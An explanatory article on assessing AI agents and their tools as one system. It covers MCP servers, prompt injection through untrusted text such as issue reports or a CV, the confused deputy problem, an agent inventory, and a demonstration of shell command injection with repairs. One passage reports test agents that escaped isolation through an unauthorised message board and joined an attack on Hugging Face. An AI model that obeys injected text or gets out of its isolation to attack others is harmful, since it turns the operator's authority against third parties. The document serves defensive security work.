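# How AI agents inherit the security flaws of their tools, and how to assess agent and tools as one system

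## What an AI agent takes on when it is given a tool

An AI agent is a language model that a program, called the host application, runs in a loop. Claude Desktop and the code editor Visual Studio Code are two examples of host applications. The model writes out an action, the host application carries it out and returns the result, and the model picks the next action. Everything an agent can do beyond producing text comes from its tools, which are functions or programs that the model can call, such as a file reader, a search command or an email sender.

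Tools are software, and like other software they have vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let an attacker make a system do something its operator never meant to allow. An agent that can call a tool can also trigger the tool's flaws, with whatever access the operator has given it. It makes sense to assess the agent and its tools as one system, because a reviewer who examines only the model will miss an insecure file reader, and one who examines only the file reader may accept a flaw that outsiders could not reach until an agent began using the tool.

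### One tool call, from request to result

Suppose a user asks an agent with a search tool to find the notes on a laptop that mention otters. The host application sends the model the request and a description of every available tool. Each description includes the tool's name, a plain-language explanation, and a schema, which is a formal list of the arguments the tool accepts and their types. The model reads these and writes a tool call, a structured request that names the tool ("search") and the value to pass to it ("otters"). The host application extracts the call from the model's output, finds the matching tool and runs it. The tool searches the notes and returns the matches, which the host application adds to the conversation. The model then either answers the user or makes another call.

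The model usually writes sensible tool calls, and developers train models to refuse suspicious ones. But nothing enforces this behavior, so a security reviewer cannot rely on the model to check anything.

The host application mostly checks a tool call's format. It can confirm that a tool called "search" exists and that "otters" is text, as the schema requires, but a file path or an entire command line is also text. It also cannot determine from the call where a value came from. *ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on six agent frameworks, including LangGraph, AutoGen and CrewAI. All six carried out a call whose tool and arguments an outsider had chosen, because a correctly formatted call looks the same whoever wrote it. The paper concludes that a tool should treat its arguments as untrusted even when they arrive from the agent in the normal way.

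A host application can also stop and ask the user for approval. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, describes this step as the main defence against agents' mistakes and often the only one. Its value depends on what the user sees. A prompt that shows only the word "search" gives the user very little to judge.

That leaves the tool, the only part where the value's purpose is known, but many tools don't check the value. Ananto and colleagues tested 3,405 tools from 273 open-source packages and verified bugs in 343 of the tools, about one in ten, spread over 118 of the packages. A typical bug of this kind is a file tool whose description says it stays inside one folder but whose code opens any path it receives. The tool returns the file and reports success, so a test that only looks for crashes will miss the bug. The count measures how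 tools handle hostile values they receive; the study deliberately did not measure how often an attacker could get a working agent to send one.

The search results then enter the conversation as text, in the same stream as the user's request, and the model processes them before generating its next step. This stage is easy to forget because the call seems to be over.

### Untrusted text and prompt injection

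Some of those notes may be emails from strangers. Untrusted text is any text reaching the model that an outsider could have written, such as a web page, an issue report or a tool's output. Prompt injection happens when untrusted text makes the model follow an outsider's instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, imagines a job candidate who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's CV-scoring system to approve it.

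The comparison in that title is to a famous attack on databases, in which text that a visitor types into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never reads the text as a command. David C argues that a language model offers no such separation. It receives one run of text and predicts what comes next. Developers can mark some of the text as data, or train the model to give it less weight, but neither guarantees that the model will treat it only as data. David C therefore expects that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, and recommends judging the potential damage by assuming the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools.

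That rule still applies to an agent whose model resists nearly every injection attempt. Resistance makes a successful attack less likely, so it belongs in an estimate of likelihood. But it doesn't reduce the harm a successful attack could do, which depends on the tools and what they can reach.

### MCP, and where its servers run

Many agents now get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. Before a common standard existed, every host application needed its own connector for every tool or data source, so ten applications and twenty sources could mean two hundred connectors. With MCP, each application and each source implements the standard once. Developers have adopted it quickly. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement of the current version, dated July 28, its main software kits are downloaded close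 to half a billion times a month. Automated builds download the same package repeatedly, so the number of users must be far smaller.

An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent through MCP. The 273 packages in the *ToFu* tests were MCP servers. The word "server" is misleading because many of these programs run on the user's own laptop, and Gaire and colleagues warn that this confusion causes misunderstandings about what a server can reach. The current Model Context Protocol (2026) specification has two standard ways of connecting, which differ greatly in security.

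A local server is a program that the host application starts on the same machine. It runs with the user's privileges, so it can read, change, run or contact anything the user's account can. On most laptops that includes documents, source code and the keys that log the user in to other machines. It can also include environment variables, the named values that an operating system gives a program when it starts, which often hold passwords for online services. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) states that local servers inherit the user's environment. The Model Context Protocol debugging guide is more exact. It states that a local server automatically receives only a limited subset of the variables, and that any others come from a configuration file. An assessor who wants to know which passwords a local server holds should therefore start by reading that file.

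A local server is not isolated from the rest of the machine unless the operator adds a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what a running program can reach. According to the Model Context Protocol security policy, the local connection does not provide a sandbox, and a malicious local server can already execute any code because the user has run it.

A remote server runs on another machine, and the host application sends it requests over the network. It cannot open files on the user's laptop, but it receives the arguments that the agent sends and can reach whatever databases and accounts its operator has connected to it. An attacker may also be able to skip the agent and call the server directly. Padilla confirmed 640 MCP servers on the public internet in July 2026 and tested 414 of them, of which 91.8% did not use OAuth, the usual standard for delegated logins. Some of these may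 have used another form of login, so the share with none could be lower. The 640 servers had 687 tools that would run system commands with no access control. Large companies probably don't depend on these servers. Within one three-day interval, 41.6% of the confirmed servers disappeared, which looks more like people experimenting. But even an experimental server can let an attacker run commands on its machine if it has a command tool and no login.

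The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification's page on tools says that servers MUST validate all inputs, control access and clean up their outputs, while host applications SHOULD ask the user to confirm sensitive operations and SHOULD show the arguments before making the call. In the specification, MUST is binding, while SHOULD allows exceptions for a good reason. The MCP overview also says that hosts must get the user's explicit consent before invoking any tool, but that "must" is in lower case and so has only its everyday meaning. According to the same overview, the protocol cannot enforce its security principles, so a server can communicate correctly over MCP without validating anything.

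The July 2026 version gives still more responsibility to the people who write and run servers. It removed sessions, which let a server recognise successive requests as one conversation. A server that needs to remember something, such as a shopping basket, now gives the model an identifier, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument in later calls. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* therefore says that servers must never accept the identifier as proof of who is calling. Reporting on the change for SecurityWeek, Townsend describes security decisions moving from the protocol to server developers and platform operators. An assessor can conclude very little from the fact that a system uses the current version of MCP.

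### The three sources of inherited risk

An attack surface is all the points where an attacker can supply input to a system or act on it. The *attack surface* glossary entry from NIST, the US standards institute, also includes the points where an attacker could get data out, which matters for an agent with an email tool. An agent's inherited attack surface is the part that comes from its tools, their settings and the code they depend on.

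The most familiar flaws an agent inherits are those in the tool's own code. Many tools work through a shell, the program that interprets command lines and gives some characters a special meaning. If a search tool inserts the search term directly into a command line, a term containing such characters can change what the command does. This flaw, which lets input meant as data run as a command, is called command injection.

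An agent can also inherit security flaws from a tool's default settings, even if the tool's code has no bugs. The tool might accept connections from any machine on the network, or require no password, until somebody changes the configuration. Security people call such a setting an insecure default.

Finally, the agent takes on the code that the tool depends on. A small tool may pull in dozens of libraries by other authors, each with libraries of its own. Padilla cites earlier research on npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages, in which a single vulnerable package could expose hundreds of thousands of projects that relied on it, many indirectly.

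One review rarely catches flaws in a tool's code, its configuration and its libraries. Reading the tool's source code reveals the pasted search term, but not how a particular operator has configured the tool, and the libraries are usually in other repositories. The tool's author can fix its code and the operator can change a setting, but fixing a library requires its maintainer to release an update and everyone who uses it to install that update.

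All of these flaws are older than AI agents. *Model Context Protocol Security* (2026), from the security industry group Coalition for Secure AI, also separates traditional threats that AI and MCP amplify from new kinds of attack.

### Why an agent changes an old flaw

Suppose the search tool with the pasted search term began as a script on one programmer's laptop, and only the programmer could type a search term into it. The programmer could already run any command on that laptop, so exploiting the flaw would have gained them nothing, and a reviewer could reasonably have left it alone.

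Now the programmer connects the script to an agent and asks the agent to read new bug reports and search the code for the function names they mention. Anyone on the internet can file a bug report. The model reads a stranger's report, takes a name from it, and passes that name to the script as the search term. The stranger can now put characters of their choosing on a command line that runs under the programmer's account, although the script has not changed.

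The model can deliver the bad value without being tricked, by copying the function name exactly as it appears in the report. This route therefore stays open even if the model is trained to ignore an outsider's instructions, but changing the script so that it never pastes text into a command line closes it. Prompt injection would give the stranger more control, since the hostile text could then steer the agent towards the flawed tool.

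### The confused deputy

In 1988, Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* gave computer security a name for a similar problem. It describes an incident from about eleven years earlier, involving a compiler (a program that translates source code) on a computer shared by many customers. The operators let the compiler write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. Customers could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One customer named the billing file, which was in the same system directory. The customer had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

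Hardy concluded that the compiler acted for both the operators and the customer, with authority from each, but had no way to specify which authority it was using when it opened a file. The code for writing output was correct when it was written, Hardy notes, and "became wrong" when the operators granted the extra permission. Similarly, the programmer's search script was good enough until someone connected it to an agent.

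Like the compiler, an agent holds its operator's authority, takes in text from people who have none, and can use that authority on their behalf. The remedy, however, doesn't carry over well to agents. Hardy's colleagues first let the compiler switch explicitly between its two authorities, but soon found that some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred a capability, which is a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to use it. The customer would give the compiler a reference to their own output file, but couldn't give it one to the billing file because they never had one. This works because a compiler follows fixed code and keeps the customer's reference separate from its own reference to the billing file. A language model receives its operator's instructions and the stranger's bug report in one run of text, which is why David C calls it "inherently confusable".

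Hardy's remedy still works one level down, in the tool, which does follow fixed code. The security company Quarkslab's *Agentic AI the confused deputy problem* gives the example of a medical assistant that starts to reveal other patients' records. Rewording the assistant's instructions is the wrong repair. If the records tool takes the patient's identity from the login, and never from the model, then a confused model can ask for another patient's file and the tool will refuse. (MCP's own documentation uses "confused deputy" more narrowly, for a flaw in servers that handle logins to other services. Readers who meet the term there should not take it to cover the whole problem.)

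### Flawed, malicious and merely powerful tools

If a private document reaches a stranger after an agent uses a tool, there are three distinct explanations, which people often confuse.

The tool may be flawed because its author made an honest mistake, as with the file reader that was supposed to stay in one folder but didn't. Correcting the code and installing the corrected version removes the problem.

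The tool may instead be malicious, written by someone who wanted the document all along. Waiting for a patch is pointless in that case, since the same person writes the next version. A clean first version proves little, because a developer can publish a harmless tool and change its definition after people have installed it, as Gaire and colleagues describe. The description that a tool supplies to the model can also carry hostile instructions, which is why MCP's specification requires host applications to distrust claims about a tool's behaviour unless they trust its server. The remedy is to remove the tool and, if it is local, to assume that its author has had full access to the user's account.

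A tool with no flaws can still be dangerous because of what it is able to do. Users want an email tool that can send any document to any address. If untrusted text leads the model to send a document to a stranger, the tool has no bug to fix, and a scanner that looks for coding errors will not flag it. The security firm Bishop Fox describes such cases as ones where the tools function as designed and the permissions are valid. Narrowing what the tool can reach helps, as does keeping it away from agents that read text from outsiders.

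One product can fall into more than one category. Padilla's 687 command-running tools were powerful by design, since running commands was their advertised function, and the missing access control was a separate fault. Requiring a login would keep strangers from calling the tools directly, but an agent with a valid login could still pass along a command from a stranger's web page.

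## Listing everything the assessment has to cover

Suppose the programmer with the search script sets up a maintenance agent for a software project. Whenever a member of the public files an issue report, the host application passes the text to the model, and the agent tries to prepare a fix. It has four tools, each from its own MCP server. They search the code, run Git (the program that records changes to a project's files), write files, and send messages to the team's chat. The agent and its servers run on the programmer's laptop under the programmer's account, which also holds a key to the company's cloud service.

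The example is fictional. Before judging whether such an agent is safe to run, an assessor has to decide what counts as part of it. The most useful scope covers the model and the host application, the four tools and the code they depend on, the accounts and settings they run with, and every source of text that reaches the model.

### Why one review per part is not enough

A reviewer who tests only the model can measure how often hidden instructions in an issue report change the agent's behaviour. Those tests can't show whether the code search tool handles its search term safely or pastes it into a command line, because the model never receives the tool's code.

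A reviewer who reads only the code search tool will easily find the pasted term, but how urgent the flaw is depends on who writes that term, as it did with the programmer's script. That information is in the agent's configuration, which the tool's reviewer has no reason to open.

Neither reviewer would come across the cloud key. It is stored in a file in the developer's account, and the code search tool can open that file because it runs under the same account.

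*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other agencies from the US, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, calls component-level analysis "insufficient" for agents because risks often come from the way parts interact. In one of its scenarios, a procurement agent has broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and gains the agent's privileges, which are enough to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action. The scenario is hypothetical, so it doesn't prove the argument, but it shows how a reviewer could correctly rate a tool as low-risk and still miss the danger.

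An operating system does not trust the programs it runs, and it limits them from outside. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues for treating the model the same way, as an untrusted component inside a system that enforces the rules. The paper concedes that applying operating-system mechanisms to agents raises unsolved research problems. Even with those problems unsolved, an assessor should list the model as a part that can fail, and never as the safeguard for the other parts.

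Published threat models, which state what an attacker can do and what the defender assumes, often have a narrower scope. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) assumes that the underlying systems work correctly, so all the risk comes from how agents use them. That is reasonable for a study of excessive privileges, but an assessor who made the same assumption would leave out every bug of the sort that Ananto and colleagues found.

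### What separate reviews do well

There are still good reasons to review parts separately. The people who maintain a Git server can fix a flaw found in it, while a finding about the whole system may have no clear owner. Results can also be reused. If fifty agents in a company use the same Git server, one careful review of its code can serve them all. Ananto and colleagues could test thousands of tools partly because they did not have to build a working agent around each one.

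The most serious problem with assessing an agent and its tools together is how much there is to cover. Four tools make 6 possible pairs and twenty make 190, not counting longer sequences. Updating any one tool can mean reassessing every pair that includes it, and few teams could repeat a full assessment each time a library changed.

A sensible compromise is to keep the separate reviews but have each reviewer write down the conditions under which the result holds. For example, the code search tool might pass "as long as only trusted people supply the search term". Whoever assesses the agent can then check the conditions against the actual setup without reading the code again. The maintenance agent doesn't meet the search tool's condition, because strangers write the issue reports.

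This saves a lot of work, but reviewers can only write down the conditions they think of. The people who wrote the compiler in Hardy's story would probably not have noted that it was safe as long as no customer named the billing file. Somebody still has to look at the whole system because, according to the survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), vulnerabilities in agents often arise from a combination of components.

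The boundary has to stop somewhere, or the assessment would take in the chat company's data centres. A workable rule is to follow each connection until it reaches something that the operator can neither inspect nor change, and to record that point. The chat service and the public issue tracker both lie outside the maintenance agent's boundary. The assessor does not examine their code, but lists them as places where text comes in or data could go out. (Vendors draw their own boundaries differently, and some disown flaws that an operator would want on the list.)

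### Finding the agents

An organisation can only assess the agents it knows about. Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* gives figures from an October 2026 report by Arrakis Security, a vendor that examined thousands of agents in its customers' production systems over twelve weeks. About 76% of the enabled agents had not run in the previous 60 days, and 44% had not run in 180, yet they kept their credentials and connections. Tal Baron, the company's chief executive, says this happens because in most companies nobody owns an agent, so nobody removes anything when people stop using it.

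An idle agent is most dangerous when an outsider can start it. Many agents start through a webhook, a web address that starts the agent when another service sends a message there. Unless the service signs its messages, the agent can't tell them from messages sent by a stranger who has learned the address. Outsiders could have started about a quarter of the dormant agents through an unsigned webhook. Across all the agents examined, 22.9% had at least one unsecured trigger, so dormant agents were apparently no harder to start than agents in general. In addition, 19% used non-expiring keys or tokens embedded in their configurations.

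Arrakis drew these figures from its own customers, who may not be typical, and a security vendor benefits when the problem looks large. Some agents also run monthly or quarterly by design. A healthy quarterly agent would often look dormant after 60 days but not after 180, so the 44% figure is safer to quote.

The report's broadest number, that 82% of agents had at least one exposure, is less informative than it sounds because a single finding covers about 70% of all the agents. Seventy percent connected to a service that Arrakis classed as sensitive, and 99.4% of those had no verified data loss prevention (software that checks outgoing data for confidential material). Some of them may have had this protection without Arrakis being able to confirm it.

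The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that an organisation keep a trusted registry of its agents and regularly compare it with the agents actually running. A running agent that isn't in the registry should be given an owner or shut down, and a registered agent that no longer runs should lose its credentials. The agencies also recommend denying access to any agent or key that isn't in the registry. Without that rule, the registry would depend on people remembering to fill it in.

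### Making the inventory

For each agent, the assessor then lists the parts, working from the installed system, because design documents go out of date.

1. List the tools and their versions. The host application's configuration names the MCP servers it connects to. List every tool each server offers, including the ones nobody uses, and add any tools built into the host application itself. Record each server's exact version, and whether a newer one can replace it without anyone deciding so. Copy out the settings in force, including those that nobody has ever changed.

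2. List what each tool depends on, meaning the libraries it loads and the other programs it starts. A software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software, supplies much of this. It may not cover a separate program that the tool launches, such as Git, so check for those by hand. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance also warns that some tools and agents load new packages while running, and no list made beforehand will include them.

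3. Find the account each server runs under. Write down what that account can read, change, run or contact, and beside it what the tool needs for its job. The difference between the two is access that somebody could take away. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI*, an opinion piece, gives the example of a purchasing specialist who can open several document repositories. An agent that summarises documents in one of them may need only to read a specific dataset.

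4. List every credential within reach of those accounts, whatever its purpose. Look in the MCP configuration file, the environment variables and the user's own folders. Record what each credential opens and when it expires, but leave the secret itself out of the inventory, or the inventory becomes one more place to steal it from.

5. Record the network position of each server: which machines can connect to it, and which machines it can contact. Test this, because an intended barrier may not exist. Help Net Security recounts an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, into agents that OpenAI was running in a test of their hacking abilities. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to communicate through an unauthorised message board. Some 700 of them went on to take part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

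6. List every source of text that reaches the model, and who can write to it. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) counts user prompts, repository contents, web data and tool responses among the external inputs. Tool descriptions belong on the list too, and so do replies from other agents. Arrakis found agents that passed tasks to a second agent with its own credentials. The first agent then received results that its own permissions would not have allowed it to obtain, so a list of its permissions would understate what it can reach.

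7. List everything that can start the agent: a person, a timetable, a webhook or another agent. For each one, note who can set it off and whether anything checks that they are who they claim to be.

Finally, the list should name a person responsible for the agent. If the assessor cannot establish an entry, they should mark it "unknown", since a blank cell is easily mistaken for "none".

### The maintenance agent's inventory

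Here is the result for the maintenance agent. The developer is its named owner.

| | Agent and host application | Code search | Git | File writing | Message sending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version | Updates itself | 0.9.1, fixed | 2.3.0, fixed | Newest at each start | 1.2.4, fixed |
| Settings | Chosen by the developer | As shipped | As shipped | As shipped | As shipped, plus a chat token |
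| Depends on | The model, over the internet | 14 libraries, the shell, a search program | 22 libraries, the Git program | 9 libraries | 61 libraries, the chat service |
| Runs under | Developer's account | Developer's account | Developer's account | Developer's account | Developer's account |
| Needs to reach | The model and the issue tracker | Project folder, to read | Project folder and code-hosting site | Project folder, to write | One chat channel |
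| Can reach | Everything the developer can, including the cloud key | The same | The same | The same | The same |
| Credentials for its job | Key for the model provider | None | Login for the code-hosting site | None | Chat token |
| Outside text it brings in | Public issue reports | Code and comments from outside contributors | Contributors' notes on their changes | None expected | None expected |
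| What can start it | Any new issue report | The agent | The agent | The agent; a network port, not yet checked | The agent |

The rows on access show the main problem. No tool needs the cloud key, but all of them can read it because they run under the developer's account. MCP's limit on environment variables doesn't help because the key is in a file. Anyone who takes control of any server, even the one that only searches code, also gets the key.

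Sharing the account also makes the logs less useful. If something uses the cloud key at three in the morning, the cloud service's log will show the developer's name. FedScoop calls this an accountability gap, because the log shows which account acted but not whether the employee or the agent was using it.

Issue reports appear only in the agent's column because the host application fetches them without using a tool. A reviewer who received only the code search column would not learn that strangers can write the search terms. The agent's column shows this, and also that the stranger who writes a report decides when the agent runs, because filing the report starts it.

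Two entries under file writing need attention before any detailed testing. The server installs its newest version each time it starts, so the code it runs may differ from the code somebody reviewed. It also listens on a network port, a numbered channel through which programs accept connections, and nobody has checked whether other machines can connect to it.

### What official guidance asks for

The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners is the most directly useful official document for this step. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency and one of the partners, announced it on May 1. The finished guidance is addressed to organisations that run agents as well as those that build them. The agencies spread their requests over several sections and provide no single inventory form. Besides the registry of agents, they ask for a registry of third-party components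 and an approved list of tools and versions that somebody regularly verifies as secure. They also refer buyers to CISA's minimum contents for an SBOM.

The agencies recommend never giving an agent broad or unrestricted access, and using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The second rule is hard to apply to the maintenance agent because it runs under a sensitive account, even though its task, drafting fixes for someone to check, sounds low-risk. An organisation that classified the agent by its task alone would approve it.

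To analyse the whole system, the agencies recommend STPA-Sec, the security version of System-Theoretic Process Analysis. Analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent, then work out which actions by which parts could cause them. For the maintenance agent, they might start from "a stranger obtains the cloud key" and look for every tool that can read the key and every tool that can send data out. The inventory lists the parts they need to consider.

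American standards for agents are less advanced. Many organisations already use SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls. NIST is developing overlays, which its *COSAiS Use Cases* describes as ways to customise those controls for a particular technology or setting. It plans one overlay for single agents and another for groups of agents working together. According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, a project page last updated on October 20, 2026, both are still proposed use cases. The only outline NIST had released by then was for predictive AI, the kind that scores loan applications or ranks CVs. An organisation cannot yet assess an agent against a NIST agent overlay, but it can apply the general catalogue to the laptop, the accounts and the servers.

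The page's title reflects an executive order of September 29, 2026, which directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The project therefore appears under two names, COSAiS and COSIS. NIST's AI centre, CAISI, has likewise become CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

That centre asked the public for evidence in January 2026, through NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). The following month it began an AI Agent Standards Initiative, whose priorities include research on agent security and identity (ExecutiveGov, *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative*). Its report on the responses, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), came out in May and found wide agreement that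 established cybersecurity practice still applies to agents but needs adapting. Because the report summarises respondents' opinions, an assessor can't use it as a standard.

In October the centre, with NSA and CISA, issued ten voluntary practices in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026). They treat inventories of assets and risks as part of ordinary preparation, and advise limiting an agent's access to what its task requires. They are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though the agencies say the practices may also apply to those who deploy such agents. In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) objects that this leaves out ordinary deployers, and calls for an inventory of deployed agents listing each one's owner, access and model. Parnes co-founded a security company and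 so has an interest in the proposal, but the practices do leave this gap.

The October practices also address a different danger from the one in most of the maintenance agent's inventory, namely agents that take significant actions nobody instructed. They count actions caused by prompt injection as instructed, so a stranger's hostile issue report would fall outside their main subject. In one practice that still applies here, NIST, NSA and CISA advise designing controls on the assumption that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities. On that assumption, a flaw in the file-writing server belongs on the list even if no outsider can send the server text, because the agent may come across the flaw while working on its task.

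*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), NIST's newest contribution, appeared on October 27 and sets out ten tenets. According to Biometric Update's summary, *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity, separate from those of the people it works for, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. The maintenance agent meets none of these requirements because it borrows its developer's account. NIST acknowledges that existing standards and technology do not yet fully satisfy every tenet, and it has not yet published its detailed practice guide, but a developer can already create a separate account for the agent.

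## Tracing outside text into a shell command

The maintenance agent's inventory shows that its code search tool depends on the shell and that strangers can influence the search terms by filing issue reports. The assessor now has to find out whether a stranger's text can reach the shell in a form that runs a command.

Command injection is a sensible flaw to look for first. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) collected 53 reported vulnerabilities in 45 MCP servers for *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*. Of these vulnerabilities, 27 were command injection and nine were path traversal, the next most common kind, in which a file path leads outside the folder it should stay in. Researchers may report command injection more often partly because it is easy to search for.

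### How a file name turns into a command

Here is a small tool, written in Python, that counts the lines in a file.

```python
import subprocess

def count_lines(file_name):
    command = "wc -l " + file_name
    result = subprocess.run(command, shell=True, capture_output=True, text=True)
    return result.stdout
```

The tool counts lines with `wc`, a program that comes with Mac and Linux computers. If the model passes the name `notes.txt`, the tool joins it to the rest of the command and gives the shell the string `wc -l notes.txt`. The shell splits the string at the spaces and runs `wc` with the option `-l` (count lines) and the file name. The tool returns the count.

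Now suppose the model passes `notes.txt; echo PLACEHOLDER` as the file name. File names can contain spaces and semicolons, and the value is text, as the tool's schema requires, so the host application lets it through. The string that reaches the shell is now this:

```
wc -l notes.txt; echo PLACEHOLDER
```

In a command line, a semicolon separates one command from the next. The shell therefore counts the lines in `notes.txt` and then runs `echo`, which prints whatever follows it. The tool returns the count with the word PLACEHOLDER underneath.

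The person who chose the file name has run a command that the tool's author never wrote. This one only prints a word, which is harmless, but the shell would run a damaging command the same way, with all the privileges of the account the tool runs under.

The author meant the value to be the name of one file, but the shell received the name and the command as a single string, with nothing to mark where the author's part ended. Deleting semicolons from file names would be a poor fix because other characters can cause the same problem.

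### Repairing the tool

The better repair is to leave the shell out.

```python
def count_lines(file_name):
    result = subprocess.run(["wc", "-l", file_name], capture_output=True, text=True)
    return result.stdout
```

The tool now passes a list of three items and no longer sets `shell=True`. Python starts `wc` directly and passes it the other two items unchanged. If the model sends the same odd file name, `wc` looks for a file whose full name is `notes.txt; echo PLACEHOLDER` and reports an error when it doesn't find one. The semicolon is still in the name, but no program treats it as special.

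Python's *subprocess* documentation confirms that a program can safely pass any character this way, because Python doesn't start a shell unless the programmer asks for one. It lists one exception, which is that Windows may open a batch file (a script of Windows commands) in a shell even if the programmer didn't ask for one. In that case, Python will not have escaped the special characters, that is, marked them so that the shell treats them as ordinary text.

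The reviewer should check whether a tool starts a shell, even when its code passes the command as a list in square brackets. A programmer can pass a list and still leave `shell=True` in place, or write a list whose first item is the shell itself.

The new version can't run a second command, but it will still count the lines in any file that the account can read. It needs a check on the value too:

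```python
from pathlib import Path

PROJECT = Path("/home/dev/project").resolve()

def count_lines(file_name):
    path = (PROJECT / file_name).resolve()
    if not path.is_relative_to(PROJECT):
        raise ValueError("That file is outside the project folder")
    result = subprocess.run(["wc", "-l", str(path)], capture_output=True, text=True)
    return result.stdout
```

The `resolve` step follows any links and any instructions to go up a folder to find where the path leads. The tool then refuses paths outside the project. If it checked the path before resolving it, it could approve one that leads outside the project. Passing the arguments as a list doesn't by itself prevent argument injection, in which a program reads a value that starts with a hyphen as one of its options. Using the full path does prevent it, because the full path starts with a slash.

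A tool that keeps the shell can reject suspicious characters, but MITRE's *CWE-78*, the entry for this flaw in the standard catalogue of software weaknesses, treats such checks as a second line of defence. One reason is that some fields need those characters. MITRE's example is an email subject line, which can legitimately contain a semicolon. A code search tool has the same problem, since programmers often search for semicolons.

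Checks work best when the tool needs to accept only a few values. In an example from GitHub's *Uncontrolled command line*, the caller may ask for "list" or "stat", and the program looks up its own fixed command for each, so the caller's text never becomes part of a command.

Repairs to real servers are often larger than these examples. The repairs that Shi and colleagues examined changed an average of 204 lines of code in more than three files. That average covers every kind of flaw in their collection, and a few large updates could have raised it. Still, a server that builds commands in ten places needs ten repairs, and it is easy to miss one. Four of 41 repaired vulnerabilities were still exploitable. An assessor who reads "fixed command injection" in a tool's release notes should therefore check the code again.

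### Taint analysis

In the line-counting tool, the flaw is visible at a glance. In a real tool, the argument may pass through several functions and files before it reaches a command, changing its name on the way. Taint analysis is a method for following it. The analyst treats outside data as tainted and traces where it goes. Semgrep, which makes a code scanner, uses these terms in its documentation:

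- A source is a place where tainted data enters. For a tool, that means its arguments.
- A propagator is a step that carries the data onward, such as an assignment or a function call.
- A sanitizer is a step that makes the data safe, or checks it and rejects what isn't.
- A sink is an operation that would be dangerous with tainted data, such as a call that runs a command.

A path from a source to a sink with no effective sanitizer on it is a likely vulnerability.

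Scanners for ordinary websites usually treat the visitor's request as the source of tainted data. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) argues that scanners for agents need a longer list of sources, including retrieved documents, the output of other tools and the arguments the model writes. A scanner that recognises only web requests as sources could pass a flawed agent tool because its rules would not mark any of the tool's input as tainted.

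Tracing by hand is usually quicker when the analyst starts at the sinks, the lines that run commands, because a tool tends to have few of them. The analyst searches for those lines and follows each value in them back to its source.

A tool can contain a sink without having a flaw. Cui (2026) illustrates this in *Beyond Predefined Sinks* with three tools that contain the same command-running call. The first sends its argument straight to the call. The second replaces the argument with a fixed value beforehand, so the caller can't influence the command. The third checks the argument against a list of permitted values. A search for the call would flag all three, although only the first is plainly unsafe. The safety of the third depends on how good its list is.

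Cui's analyser found 23,866 sensitive operations in 67 open-source agent projects, counting file and network access as well as commands. It traced 41% of them to a source. Some of the others probably have a source that it missed, since it mostly follows values within one stretch of code. Cui also ran a smaller group of projects and reproduced 22 behaviours. Twenty had effective protection under the conditions tested, one was a confirmed vulnerability, and one was awaiting disclosure. Those 22 were not a random sample, so the ratio is weak evidence about agents in general, but an assessor who reported every sensitive operation as a flaw would waste a lot of developers' time.

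### Tracing the code search tool

The relevant part of the maintenance agent's code search tool looks like this:

```python
def search_code(term):
    term = term.strip()
    return run_search(term)

def run_search(text):
    command = f'grep -rn "{text}" /home/dev/project'
    result = subprocess.run(command, shell=True, capture_output=True, text=True)
    return result.stdout
```

The sink is the call to `subprocess.run`, which starts a shell. Its command contains `text`, which `run_search` received from `search_code`. In `search_code`, the same value is named `term`. The model supplies `term`, so the trace has reached a source.

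A scanner that examines one function at a time could miss this, because nothing in `run_search` itself shows that an outsider might have written `text`. GitHub's CodeQL scanner can follow data within one function or across a whole program, though GitHub warns that whole-program analysis takes more time and computing power. For a small tool, it is usually worth running.

The tool's author put quotation marks around the search term so that people could search for phrases with spaces. The quotation marks also stop the shell from treating a semicolon as the end of a command, so the placeholder from the line-counting example would do nothing here, and a tester who tried only that value might pass the tool. The tool still has the flaw, because a quotation mark inside the search term ends the quoted part early, and the shell gives some characters a special meaning even between double quotation marks.

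The assessor can now add the inventory's record of who writes the search terms and trace the text from its outside author to the shell.

| Stage | What happens to the text | Would it stop a hostile value? |
|---|---|---|
| Issue report | A stranger writes a function name | No |
| Model | Copies the name into a tool call, sometimes changing it | Not reliably |
| Host application | Checks that the search term is text | No |
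| `search_code` | Removes spaces from both ends | No |
| `run_search` | Places the term between quotation marks in a command | No |
| Shell | Interprets the whole string | This is the sink |

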